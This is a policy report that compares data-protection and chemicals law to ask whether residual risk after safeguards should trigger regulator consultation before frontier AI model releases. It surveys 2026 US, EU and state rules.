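# Residual risk as a trigger for consulting a regulator before a frontier AI release

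## Background: residual risk, safeguards and the regulator's role

The developer of a new artificial intelligence (AI) model may tell a regulator that, without safeguards, the model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid, but that the company's safeguards make the danger low enough to accept. The regulator has to decide how far to rely on the claim about the safeguards. It can leave the release to the company, ask to see the evidence, or hold the model back until its own staff have checked the claim.

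Some laws deal with this kind of claim through a rule about residual risk, the risk that remains after a company has assessed its plan and done what it can to make it safer. The company must consult the regulator before going ahead if this risk is still high, but can proceed on its own if it is low. European data protection law has such a rule for handling personal data. In principle, the same rule could apply to the release of a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available. Here, the developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it.

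### Inherent risk, safeguards and residual risk

In this report, risk means the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, as defined in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can therefore be similarly risky, and a company can reduce risk by making harm either less likely or less severe.

A family with a small child has a deep swimming pool a few steps from the back door. The inherent risk is the risk the pool would pose without safeguards. The parents put up a fence with a self-closing gate, which makes the child less likely to reach the water, and learn resuscitation, which makes a fall less likely to be fatal. The residual risk is the risk that remains with both safeguards in place. For example, a guest may prop the gate open, or the child may grow old enough to climb the fence.

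Safeguards leave an AI model's underlying dangerous ability unchanged, so an estimate of residual risk holds only while the safeguards work. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who has access, and monitoring use. They can fail, for example when a user rewords a forbidden request until the model complies. A developer who can measure the dangerous ability may still have a poor idea of how often the safeguards fail.

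An AI capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, measured before taking safeguards into account, at which extra duties begin. It works like a rule that applies to every pool deeper than half a metre, whether or not the pool is fenced. A residual-risk rule instead depends on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable. They advised companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk estimates to help set those thresholds.

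### Notification, consultation and approval

A state can involve itself in a company's plans through notification, consultation or approval, in increasing order of involvement. Notification requires the company to file information with the regulator, but the company can carry on without waiting for a response, and a regulator that objects has to intervene under some other power. Consultation requires the company to pause while the regulator studies the plan and responds, typically with advice. The company then makes the decision, within whatever limits the law sets. Approval requires the company to get the regulator's permission before going ahead.

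Statutory labels are a poor guide to which of these applies. A filing labeled a notice may work as a request for permission, as happens with new chemicals in the United States. Much depends on the default rule, which sets what the company may do if the regulator does not answer by its deadline. If the company may proceed, it has in effect only notified the regulator, but if it must wait, consultation comes close to approval until the regulator answers.

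The consultation trigger is the condition that obliges a company to go to the regulator before it proceeds. It is a separate choice from how deeply the state involves itself. A law could use as its trigger the newness of a product, the quantity a company makes, the presence of a substance on a list of hazards, a capability threshold, or the level of residual risk.

Residual risk is an appealing trigger because the regulator is consulted only about models that remain risky despite their safeguards. Suppose developers release twenty frontier models in a year, tests reveal dangerous abilities in ten, and safeguards reduce the risk to a low level in eight of those ten. A regulator that had to approve every release would review twenty models. Under a capability threshold it would review ten. Under a residual-risk trigger it would review only the two where a second opinion is worth most, and the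 other eighteen releases would not be delayed. Developers would also have a reason to build better safeguards, since these could spare them the wait, and they know their own models well enough to try out safeguards faster than an agency could.

This process depends on the developer's own judgment of which releases carry enough residual risk to refer to the regulator. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may create an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. The regulator cannot tell from the cases it receives whether the developer should have referred others.

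### What four existing regimes require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), places its duties mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must carry out an impact assessment before using data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. If the assessment points to a high risk, *Article 36 Prior consultation* (2016) requires the controller to consult the national data protection regulator. The article is awkwardly worded, but regulators take this to mean a high risk that safeguards have failed to remove, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Prior Consultation*, explains. Greece's regulator, the HDPA, expects the request for consultation to describe the residual high risks and their potential consequences in detail. If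 the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice.

In the United States, section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in effect requires companies to get approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for new chemicals. The trigger is newness, which EPA's *Basic Information for the Review of New Chemicals* defines as absence from an inventory the agency keeps. Under the statute (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2604*), a company that wants to make or import a new chemical must file a premanufacture notice at least 90 days ahead, with the information it has on health and environmental effects. Some categories, such as certain polymers, are exempt. The EPA then decides, without considering costs, whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, which is the Act's standard for restricting it. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations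 made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* explains that the company may not start until the agency has made a determination and taken any associated action.

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006), requires a company to register each substance that it makes or imports in quantities of one tonne or more a year, unless an exemption applies. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) describes the registration dossier, which contains data on the substance's physical, toxic and environmental properties and, from ten tonnes a year, a report on its safety. The agency has three weeks to check that a new dossier is complete, but this check does not cover the quality of the data. The company may then start making or importing the substance unless the agency has told it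 otherwise. Registration is therefore close to notification, since quantity triggers it and industry has the main responsibility for safe use.

REACH authorisation is much stricter and applies to substances of very high concern on an EU list called Annex XIV. Each entry has a "sunset date", after which companies may not use the substance or put it on the market without permission for that specific use, whatever the quantity. *Article 58 Inclusion of substances in Annex XIV* (2007) sets the deadline for applications at least 18 months before the sunset date, and a company that applied in time may continue until a decision is made. ECHA's *How to apply for authorisation* (2021) describes two routes. An applicant can show adequate control, meaning that exposure stays below the level at which scientists expect no harmful effect. Otherwise it must show that the social and economic benefits of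 the use outweigh the risks and that it has no suitable alternative. Two ECHA committees give opinions, and the European Commission decides.

Only the GDPR uses residual risk to decide who must go to the regulator. In the two chemical regimes that work by approval, a company has to apply whatever the residual risk, which the regulator then assesses. Under REACH, an applicant who takes the adequate-control route has to prove that little risk remains under its working conditions. The EPA can add missing safeguards itself, through an order that limits how companies make or use a new chemical. A law on frontier models could follow either pattern. It could make residual risk the trigger for going to the regulator, or it could use a cruder trigger, such as a capability threshold, and leave the regulator to assess residual risk.

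### How a developer decides on a release

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of practices published just before the UK hosted an international AI safety summit, describes how a developer can decide whether to release a model. The developer first sets thresholds for action. It then tests the model for dangerous abilities through structured evaluations and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to elicit harmful behaviour. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer adds the safeguards it committed to for that threshold and assesses the residual risk, since those safeguards may be insufficient. If too much risk remains, it adds more safeguards and repeats the assessment; otherwise it releases the model. The released model still carries some risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in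 the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon using the model's instructions. The UK government also suggested that developers voluntarily notify the authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before release, once they have assessed the residual risk.

### What a residual-risk rule has to settle

A consultation rule would apply once a developer has added its safeguards and is judging the risk that remains. Whoever drafts the rule has to define a trigger that developers can recognise in their own test results, and has to fit the rule to the government reviews of AI models that began in 2026. The drafter also needs a way to measure the remaining risk. This is difficult because the developer has to estimate, before release, how often strangers will get past safeguards that most of them have never seen.

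Whether the remaining risk counts as too high also depends on the standard used. The EPA must ignore costs when it judges a new chemical, while an applicant for REACH authorisation can succeed because of the substance's benefits. A powerful and useful model might therefore fail under the first approach and pass under the second. The developer, the regulator or an outside tester could make that judgement, and the law has to say whose view prevails when they disagree.

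A consultation rule also needs to say what happens if the regulator doesn't reply. Under REACH registration, a company can start making or importing a chemical if it hears nothing for three weeks, but in the United States a new chemical stays off the market until the EPA has made its determination. The rule should also specify whether a regulator that thinks the risk is too high can only advise the company, or can order stronger safeguards, a narrower release, or no release at all.

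## The model in data protection law: consult if risk stays high

The GDPR's residual-risk trigger has applied since 25 May 2018, so there is some record of how organisations behave under it. The procedure consists of Article 35, on the impact assessment, and Article 36, on consulting the regulator.

### From the assessment to the regulator's answer

A hospital that wants its doctors to carry patient records on laptops must first decide whether the plan is likely to result in a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". That phrase in Article 35 mainly concerns privacy but also covers matters such as discrimination and freedom of movement. The article gives three examples of high-risk processing: automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. Other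 kinds of processing can qualify too. National regulators must publish lists of processing that needs an assessment, and may also list processing that does not.

Regulators offer a rule of thumb for cases in between. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, set out ten criteria in the first version of its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). They include sensitive data, vulnerable people, large scale and new technology. A plan that meets two or more criteria generally needs an assessment. A hospital's patient records meet at least two, since the data are sensitive and patients are vulnerable. An online magazine that emails the same daily digest to all its subscribers meets none. A controller whose plan meets two criteria but who still thinks the risk is not high must document its reasons thoroughly.

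The assessment has four required parts. The hospital describes what it will do with the data and why, considers whether this is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the patients, and sets out the measures it will take against those risks. A typical corporate risk assessment would instead estimate what a data breach would cost the hospital. If the hospital has a data protection officer, it must ask for that person's advice, and where appropriate it must also seek the views of the patients or their representatives.

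The hospital next chooses safeguards. For records on laptops, the Article 29 Working Party suggested full disk encryption, sound management of the encryption keys, access controls and secure backups. The hospital then reassesses the risk with these in place, and may repeat both steps. If the risk has fallen far enough, the hospital can go ahead without contacting the regulator. It keeps the assessment on file and reviews it when the risk changes.

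The Working Party's examples of risk that stays high are harm that people may be unable to overcome and harm that seems obviously bound to happen. The second would apply to an organisation that knows of a security hole in its system and cannot close it.

The hospital must then consult the regulator. Its filing must include the full assessment, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards, the division of responsibilities if other organisations are involved, and the contact details of any data protection officer. The Greek regulator, the HDPA, also asks the applicant to explain in detail why it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level, given the available technology and its cost, and why it needs to go ahead anyway.

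Under *Article 36 Prior consultation*, the regulator has up to eight weeks from receiving the request to respond, and can take six more if the case is complex. It must announce and explain any extension within the first month. It can also pause these periods while it waits for information it has requested, so the process can take longer than fourteen weeks. In the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR's procedure after leaving the EU, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) first takes up to ten days to say whether it accepts the case for consultation.

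The hospital consulted the regulator because it judged the remaining risk to be high, but the regulator assesses whether the plan would infringe the GDPR. Article 36 mentions poorly identified or poorly mitigated risk as a particular reason to think it would. The regulator must give the hospital written advice only if it finds a likely infringement. This test works because the GDPR contains many other rules for the regulator to apply, such as the requirement to collect no more data than the purpose needs. A frontier AI law that copied only the consultation procedure would leave the regulator without any such rules to apply to the developer's plan.

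Consultation can end in a prohibition, because the regulator may use any of its ordinary powers under the GDPR as well as give advice. The ICO lists the possible outcomes from least to most severe. The regulator may let the controller proceed, advise it on reducing the risk further, officially warn it that the plan would probably break the law, or limit or ban the processing.

### The wording of Article 36

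The trigger has a drafting problem. Article 36 applies where the assessment indicates "a high risk in the absence of measures taken by the controller" to mitigate it. Read literally, the test is whether the hospital's plan would be high risk without any safeguards, which is its inherent risk. Unencrypted patient records on a lost laptop are plainly a high risk, so the hospital would have to consult however good its encryption was.

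Almost everyone else who has to carry out an assessment would also have to consult the regulator, because an assessment is compulsory when a high risk is likely. Regulators would receive files from nearly every hospital, from banks that screen customers against credit databases, and from employers that monitor their staff's internet use.

Recitals 84 and 94, two of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the GDPR, point to residual risk instead. They call for consultation where the controller cannot reduce a high risk by appropriate measures, given the available technology and the cost. Recitals help interpret an article but cannot override its text, so the article's wording still matters. The two can be reconciled by reading "in the absence of measures" as describing a controller that has no adequate measures to offer. This reading is slightly strained, but it gives the second look at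 the risk a purpose.

Regulators have settled on residual risk as the trigger for consultation. The Working Party did so in 2017, and the ICO tells controllers they need not consult if they have reduced a high risk so that it is no longer high. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the same view. *Accountability on the ground Part II* (2018), the European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance for the EU's own institutions, also refers to high residual risks.

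The choice of reading matters most when a controller is wrong about its own safeguards. If the hospital encrypts its laptops but lets doctors keep the password on a label under the keyboard, the literal reading still requires it to consult the regulator, which might then notice the labels. Under the residual reading, the hospital doesn't consult because it believes it has dealt with the risk. Article 36 mentions insufficiently identified risk as a reason for the regulator to step in, but a controller that has missed a risk is unlikely to report it.

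The same would be true of an AI developer that overrates its filters. On the literal reading, Article 36 would work much like a capability threshold, and the developer would have to file anyway. A legislature should state in the operative text which reading it wants for frontier models. Data protection regulators could fix Article 36 through guidance partly because the wording mattered little in any single case, but a developer with a valuable model waiting for release would have good reason to litigate over the wording.

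### How often controllers consult

Use of the procedure has been low and very uneven. For *The requests for prior consultation*, a commentary on a Polish data protection site, Osiej and Czarnecki (2020) asked regulators across Europe how many requests they had received, and compared the answers with the number of fines some of those regulators had imposed.

| Country | Requests for consultation | Fines imposed |
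|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | not given |
| Sweden | 30 | not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 |
| Poland | none that led to advice | 9 |

The requests total 176 over a little more than two years, and half came from Finland. The figures date from October 2020 and cover only the regulators that replied. Germany's single request may be an undercount, because federal and state authorities divide the work there. But the undercount would have to be very large to explain the gap, since Germany has more than 80 million people and Finland has about 5.5 million.

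A controller filed Poland's first request for prior consultation in October 2018. The request had a defective power of attorney and lacked some of the contents that Articles 35 and 36 require, so the Polish regulator declined to give advice. The regulator also told Osiej and Czarnecki that it had received a few letters headed "request for prior consultation" that actually asked how to handle personal data in particular situations.

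If one regulator logs such letters as consultations and another rejects them, their totals in the table will differ even for similar behaviour. Finland's lead could therefore come partly from looser counting or a more welcoming regulator.

### Why so few

The most charitable explanation for the low number of consultations is that controllers do reduce their risks. The Polish regulator described consultation as meant for an exceptional situation, in which a controller cannot find a secure way to do what it plans. In ordinary data processing, a company can encrypt the data, collect less of it, keep it for a shorter time or drop the riskiest feature, and most will prefer any of these to a wait of two or three months. On this view, a low count means that the trigger works, because the prospect of consultation has led companies to make their plans safer.

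This probably explains much of the low total, but it cannot explain the differences between countries. German hospitals, banks and insurers handle much the same kinds of data as Finnish ones, with similar technology. They are unlikely to be removing high risks almost every time while Finnish ones fail in dozens of cases.

Osiej and Czarnecki put more weight on fear of fines. In their practice in Poland, they found managers reluctant to contact a regulator that seemed increasingly willing to impose them. The table offers some support, since Germany had the most fines and the fewest requests, while Finland had many requests and only five fines. They acknowledged that they had too little data to establish a cause, and that consultation might instead reduce fines by preventing violations. The United Kingdom fits their explanation badly, because its regulator had imposed fewer fines than Finland's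 but received a ninth as many requests from a population about twelve times as large.

They also thought the fear was misplaced. They argued that the regulator's binding opinion in effect removes the risk of a later finding against the controller, because the controller consults before it starts. This overstates the protection, since Article 36 describes the response as "written advice" and lets the regulator use its enforcement powers in the same case. A favourable reply would surely make a later fine less likely, but an unfavourable one can stop the project on evidence the controller supplied. A manager could therefore rationally keep quiet out of this fear, though doing so may break the law.

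The third explanation is that the controller decides for itself whether it has to consult. Recital 94 explicitly refers to the controller's own opinion that it cannot mitigate the risk by reasonable means, and the GDPR sets no numerical threshold for high risk. An organisation that scores its remaining risk as "medium" can start immediately, while one that scores the same risk as "high" has to prepare a filing and wait. Even without any dishonesty, a team that has worked on a project for a year will tend to resolve its doubts in the project's favour.

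Osiej and Czarnecki suspected something close to this, attributing part of the low use of consultation to unreliable risk assessments that never identify the cases that call for it. Counting requests cannot test this explanation, because a well-mitigated plan and a badly assessed one both produce no request. A regulator has the power to demand the assessments, so it could take a random sample from controllers that did not consult and check how many had left a high risk in place. For frontier AI, where a handful of developers release a few dozen models a year, a regulator could check every such assessment rather than a sample.

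Some data protection rules can require consultation regardless of the controller's own view of the risk. Article 36 allows national law to require consultation and prior authorisation for tasks carried out in the public interest, including public health, so a country could make the hospital ask permission. Irish regulations can make consultation mandatory for certain types of processing. Under the EDPS guidance, EU institutions consult either when residual risk is high or when the processing is on a mandatory list. A frontier AI law could similarly use residual risk as the general trigger and always require consultation for a short list of dangerous capabilities.

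### The penalty for not consulting

A controller that fails to consult when it should faces a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1 billion.

The Article 29 Working Party pointed out that the same maximum fine applies to a controller that skips a required assessment or carries it out incorrectly. Article 36 applies when the assessment indicates a high risk, so a company whose assessment wrongly shows a low risk could argue that it never had a duty to consult. The regulator can still fine the company for the faulty assessment, but it must first obtain the document and show that the company's judgement was wrong, not just debatable, which is much harder than showing that a company missed a filing deadline.

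### Reforms in the EU and the UK

Neither the EU nor the UK has rewritten the consultation procedure. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and all its data protection changes are now in force. The ICO's guidance, which includes a notice confirming this, still describes a trigger based on residual risk and a limit of eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify several digital laws. The text appears in the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), which collects member states' responses. The proposal would change Article 35 but not Article 36. It would replace separate national lists with one EU list of processing that needs an assessment and one of processing that does not, and add a common template and method for assessments. The European Data Protection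 Board, which brings together the national regulators, would draft these within nine months of the law's application, and the Commission would adopt them.

Since then, the argument has mostly been about who controls the lists. Germany wanted the Board to adopt them without the Commission. Lexgo, a Belgian legal news site, reported that the Board and the EDPS took a similar position in a joint opinion in February 2026, welcoming the harmonisation but asking for the Board to be in charge. A May compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) gave the lists to the Board and left the Commission an optional role in adopting the template. It did not address Article 36 either. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that three-way negotiations would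 follow, so the omnibus was still a proposal.

It could nevertheless change how often controllers consult. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that wider exemptions from assessment could reduce the role of prior consultation and leave more of the judgement to controllers' internal processes. A controller that does not have to assess its plan will never reach the second look at the risk, which is the step that can lead to consultation. The common method could instead lead to more consultation, because a shared scale for scoring risk would make it harder for a company to call a risk medium when its competitors call it high. The overall effect depends largely on how long the list of exemptions is. A frontier AI law would raise the same issue if it exempted, for example, updated versions of a model that the developer had already assessed.

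## What sets off government review of frontier models today

No rule for frontier models in force in December 2026 has a residual-risk trigger like the GDPR's. The rules apply according to how much computation went into training a model or how well it does on tests of dangerous ability, both of which a developer knows before it has settled on its safeguards. Some rules then require the developer to assess the remaining risk, but the result doesn't affect which developers are covered.

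### Compute, capability and residual risk

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute trigger is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the figure from its plans before training starts, and different people will reach much the same estimate. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because the count is the same whether the model learned mostly poetry or mostly computer security, and better training methods keep making smaller runs more capable. A capability trigger is closer to what worries governments, but it requires a trained model and a good test. A residual-risk trigger also requires an estimate of how well the safeguards will hold.

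Suppose a developer knows in January that its planned training run of 3 × 10^26 operations will exceed the compute thresholds now in law. In June its tests show that the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals use. By August the developer has added filters, identity checks and monitoring, and concludes that little risk remains. A compute trigger would have alerted a government in January and a capability trigger in June, while a residual-risk trigger would not have alerted it at all. If the developer is right about its safeguards, the earlier alerts created some paperwork and perhaps some delay, but if it is wrong, the government knows about the model only because of those alerts.

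### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns defending government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3, on new models, gave several departments 60 days to set up a test and a voluntary framework.

The test is a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, meaning how good they are at tasks such as breaking into computers. The departments also had to set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model" once the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, determines in consultation with other officials that it is one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier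 AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order contains no public definition of the term. A developer therefore can't work out from published documents whether its model qualifies.

Under the framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. It may then give the government access to a covered model, under rules on confidentiality and security, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early to help secure critical infrastructure. A bank or a power company, for example, could use a model that is good at hacking to find holes in its own systems before criminals have a comparable model.

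Under the order, the government's access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Press accounts usually describe these as the 30 days before release, but the order sets no interval between the partner release and the public launch. A developer could launch to the public the day after partners receive the model, or first spend two months working with banks and utilities. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered access for a single weekend would still meet the order's terms. The IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an earlier, unsigned draft had allowed 90 days.

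Section 3 ends with a clause that bars officials from reading the section as a basis for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. A developer that ignores the framework therefore breaks no rule in the order. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for a decision at the end of the 30 days or require developers to wait for one. A later section covers the 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which bear on how voluntary the arrangement is in practice.

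The order's trigger is what this report calls a capability threshold. The benchmark measures what a model can do, and the section on designation contains no reference to filters, access limits or monitoring. Two equally capable models that meet the threshold would both be covered frontier models, even if one is sold only to vetted security firms and the other to anyone with a credit card, which makes their residual risks very different. A developer can also request a designation during development, before most of the model's safeguards exist.

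A model trained to refuse hacking requests will fail a hacking test if testers leave its refusals on, so its score will partly reflect its safeguards. Testers who want to measure ability normally ask for a version without those safeguards. The NSA's procedure is classified, so outsiders can't check which version it uses, but the word "capabilities" suggests that it tests the underlying ability.

### The unpublished framework

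The departments finished the framework on time or nearly so. On 3 August, an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House presented it to leading AI companies the next day. It still hadn't published the text in September, according to the outlet's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

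Public knowledge of the framework therefore comes from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. The fullest account is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. If the account is accurate, the framework has added two conditions to the order's cyber threshold, and national security risk could cover much more than hacking. Officials may have precise definitions that they have withheld from the companies, or they may be deciding case by case. Either way, a developer can't work out for itself whether the trigger applies, though the main purpose of a consultation trigger is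 to let it do so.

Companies were also reportedly told that they should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints. A model that is nearly ready to launch usually has most of its safeguards in place, so reviewers could try to bypass the filters, examine the monitoring plans and assess the residual risk, even though a capability threshold triggered the review. Nothing public shows whether they do. The submitted models sit in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the developer's own staff would reportedly have limited access to them during the review. That would restrict the developer's internal use of the model for up to a month, which a company has to consider before it volunteers.

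The reported exclusion of open models shows how far this trigger is from residual risk. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing. The developer's filters and monitoring don't cover copies run on other people's servers. The residual risk of an open-weight model is therefore close to its inherent risk, and a residual-risk trigger would catch such models first. The framework seems to leave them out. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the exemption the day after the White House meeting, and Nolan's sources gave the same impression. Nolan noted that the exemption would also cover the open models that most worry Washington, which come from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Exempting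 Chinese models is practical, since a voluntary American review has little to offer their developers. That reason doesn't apply to American open-weight developers, some of whom told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model at all.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump published a further set of voluntary commitments, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title does not limit the accord to some future class of system.

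The accord consists of four voluntary steps. Its signatories agree to establish "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord also suggests it may make sense, over time, to turn the steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort.

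An auditor who checks whether controls work is examining something close to residual risk. In that respect the accord goes further than the executive order. But the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. The published steps don't tie the audit to the release of a particular model, and a bad finding doesn't require anyone to tell the government. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking to self-regulation for these companies.

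### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies stricter duties to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Despite the name, a model falls into this class because of its capabilities. It must have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that definition is hard to apply directly, Article 51 presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that level.

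The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Since a company knows the size of a large training run in advance, it can give notice months before launch. In the notice, the developer can argue that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. This is the closest the Act comes to letting a developer contest the trigger. The argument has to overcome a classification based on capability, and a safeguard such as a filter does not make the model less capable.

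Once a model is in the class, the Act does address the remaining risk. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to at the time. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of complying with the Act.

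A signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model before placing it on the EU market. The report describes the model and how the developer identified, analysed and mitigated the systemic risks. It must also justify the release by explaining why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, the safety margin it has allowed, and the conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. For the hospital-software model, one such condition might be the discovery of a jailbreak, a form of words that reliably gets past the refusals. A GDPR controller that believes the risk is still high makes a similar filing when it consults the regulator, but the AI developer files because it has concluded that the risk is acceptable.

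The developer must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time it places the model on the market. The full version can follow up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has an interim report, which must contain the reasons for going ahead. A developer can therefore send the interim report on launch day and the evidence behind it up to three weeks later. This is notification in the scheme of the first section, because the model can already be on sale before the Office has a chance to disagree with the report.

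The Office has had the power to act on such disagreement since 2 August 2026. The rules for general-purpose models started to apply a year earlier, but the Act delayed their enforcement. The Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to comply with the rules, mitigate a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are strong powers for use after a release, but their effect is limited. Withdrawing a model stops it from running on the developer's servers, but stolen or published copies still work, and withdrawal does not undo intrusions already carried out with the model.

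The Code also has no step for a developer that is unsure whether the risk is acceptable. If a signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed, and it adds safeguards or narrows the release. If it finds the risk acceptable, it launches and reports. The Code makes the developer decide alone where the GDPR would require it to consult the regulator, though the developer is still free to do so.

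### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses compute as its trigger. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the law covers a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's initial training and 3 × 10^25 on later stages, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The law places heavier duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

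SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The framework must explain the developer's capability thresholds, the mitigations it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate when it decides to deploy. The UK government's 2023 catalogue of practices describes the same sequence, which ends in a judgement about residual risk. SB 53 requires developers to describe this judgement but sets no standard for it.

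The developer publishes a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new model. A large developer's report includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The report goes to the public, not to an agency, and the law sets no waiting period. California's Office of Emergency Services does receive confidential summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, by default every three months, but it learns about the risks of a public release from the published report.

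Two parts of SB 53 give the developer's own judgement some legal weight. A large developer must comply with its published framework, so if it has promised not to release a model while the remaining risk is high, doing so would break the law. But it can change the framework first, and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer therefore breaks the law if it reports that its filters work when it knows they are failing, but not if it reasonably and mistakenly believes they work. A consultation rule would be aimed mainly at developers who make that mistake.

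New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act nearly included a residual-risk test. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The wording recalls the TSCA standard for chemicals. Developers would have applied the test themselves, without consulting a regulator, to the model as released, including its safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the basis of amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits that Illinois requires.

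In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In its engrossed form, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's compute threshold and its rule that the transparency report must appear before or at deployment. It adds an annual audit of whether the developer is complying with the law. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, receives unredacted documents, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Because the audits are annual and not tied to releases, a model released just after one audit could be nearly a year old at the next, and at the current pace its developer may have replaced it by then.

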